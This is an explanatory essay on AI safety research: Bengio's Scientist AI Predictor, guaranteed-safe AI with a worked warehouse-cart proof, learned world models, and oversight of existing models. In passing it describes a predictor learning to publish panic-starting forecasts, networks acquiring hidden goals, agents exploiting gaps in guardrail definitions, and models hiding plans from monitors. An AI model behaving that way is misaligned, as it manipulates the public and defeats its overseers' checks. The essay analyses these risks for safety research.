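A system trained only to predict might still learn to influence events, because some events are easier to predict than others. Suppose a bank has a 50 per cent chance of failing. The best possible forecast has an average log loss of 0.69. If publishing a forecast of 90 per cent starts a panic that makes failure 90 per cent likely, the average loss falls to 0.33. A model trained on the results of its own published forecasts could therefore learn to publish forecasts that start panics.

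Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of training. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after it gives an answer can affect the current training run. They also forbid developers to choose between versions by how well their forecasts turned out in use. Commercial developers would find this rule hard to follow, since they normally prefer the version that works best for customers.

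The network might also develop a hidden goal by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument is that R should be tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 per cent probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

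The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues use the figure only to illustrate the scale. But the figure makes the case look stronger than it is, because a network's errors tend to share causes. A single false belief, such as that gradual emotional pressure is harmless, could produce most of the 10,000 errors at once. Nobody can calculate C or R for a real network. Testers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it. The theorem is useful because it identifies what developers would have to establish.

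### What LawZero has produced

LawZero started with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Its July 2026 paper supplies definitions, proofs and arguments. It lists what relabelling data must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm, and it leaves experimental testing to future work. That month NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) says will be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

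The paper gives little basis for estimating how much capability the design would sacrifice. Its accuracy results hold given enough data and computation, so they don't predict how a Predictor would compare with a language model given the same limited amount of each. The design also rules out starting from a pretrained language model, so it requires a new pretraining run as well as relabelled data. The Explainer adds computation to each answer. But a system that gave well-calibrated probabilities could be more useful than a chatbot for forecasting or choosing experiments, so the loss may vary a lot between tasks.

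### Guaranteed safe AI

Scientist AI's guardrail relies on a neural network's estimate of risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets a stricter standard, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states what must remain true. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, which can be weaker than a strict proof, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. The world model can leave out detail, but it must include every effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible.

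Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse cart, and the specification is that the cart never hits a barrier. The world model assumes that

- the cart's speed is at most 2 metres per second
- the distance sensor is wrong by at most 0.2 metres
- the brakes take effect within 0.5 seconds and then slow the cart by at least 2 metres per second every second.

A simple rule overrides the network and brakes when the sensor first reads 2.5 metres. The true distance is then at least 2.3 metres. The cart travels at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before the brakes take effect, and at most 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking. It therefore stops at least 0.3 metres from the barrier.

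| Situation | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Any allowed combination of speed and sensor error | Yes |
| The network drives erratically far from the barrier | Yes, because the braking rule overrides it in time |
| A wet floor halves the braking force | No. The cart needs 3 metres and hits the barrier at about 1.2 metres per second |
| A person steps in front of the cart | No. The specification mentions only the barrier |
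| Hard braking throws the load onto a worker | No, for the same reason |

The proof covers infinitely many cases, which testing could not do, and it does not require anyone to understand the network. On a wet floor the proof is still mathematically correct, but the world model is wrong about the braking. An engineer could assume the weaker braking all the time, but the cart's speed limit would then have to fall to about 1.7 metres per second, making it 15 per cent slower even on a dry floor. Such caution reduces capability, and the loss grows as the world model has to allow for more that could go wrong.

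### World models and specifications that miss harm

Nobody can write a world model by hand for a general-purpose agent the way an engineer can for a cart. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning the model from experience while building a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Earlier research has shown that the error introduced by this simplification can be measured, and that some agents can improve with a guarantee of staying safe. These results support parts of the method, but the complete system is still a research goal, and how much capability it would give up is unknown.

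A learned world model also needs more than good average accuracy. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, explains that errors in observation, memory, prediction or planning can each lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. A model could predict 99.9 per cent of journeys correctly and still be wrong about every journey across a wet floor. Search can make such errors worse, as it can with JEPA planners.

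Specifications are the harder problem. "Do not cause serious harm" is harder to define than a braking distance, and an agent could satisfy a narrow definition while causing harm that nobody listed. Bengio and colleagues face the same difficulty with their harmful event H, and write that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that H can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it, and the Predictor is never trained to get around it. This argument is convincing when the Predictor answers questions, but weaker when the guardrail checks a separate agent, because an agent trained to get its actions approved would learn to exploit gaps in the definition.

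Proofs are therefore most useful for limited properties, such as which files a program can change or how fast a machine can move. Such limits already help with general-purpose agents, as in DeepSeek's sandboxes, but they do not guarantee that everything an agent does within them is safe.

### Better oversight of existing models

The rival view is that the same effort would do more good overseeing the models people already use. Those models are far more capable than any weight-sparse transformer, and improvements in monitoring, testing or access controls can help as soon as developers adopt them. A safer design helps only if developers choose it over more capable ones. Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still betting on autonomous agents because of the immediate benefits, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

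He replies in Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* that people do not need agents to benefit from AI. That is plausible for scientific questions, but less so for work that consists of taking actions, such as running a software project. A stronger reply is that oversight may not keep up, since the UK AI Security Institute has evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor. If models become good at hiding their plans, better monitors may not be enough, and a safer design would take years to develop.

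For now, the case for spending most of the money on oversight of existing models is stronger, because these models already pose risks and the alternatives are unproven at scale. The alternatives still deserve enough funding for experiments that could change this judgement. Several would cost far less than a new frontier model. A developer could build a sparse replica of one part of an existing model's behaviour, or prove a limit on what an existing agent's software can do. Bengio and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning a pretrained language model with Scientist AI's objective and relabelled data. This would not meet their own safety requirements, but comparing the result with the original model would help to show how much capability is lost under the new objective and whether the answers become more honest.
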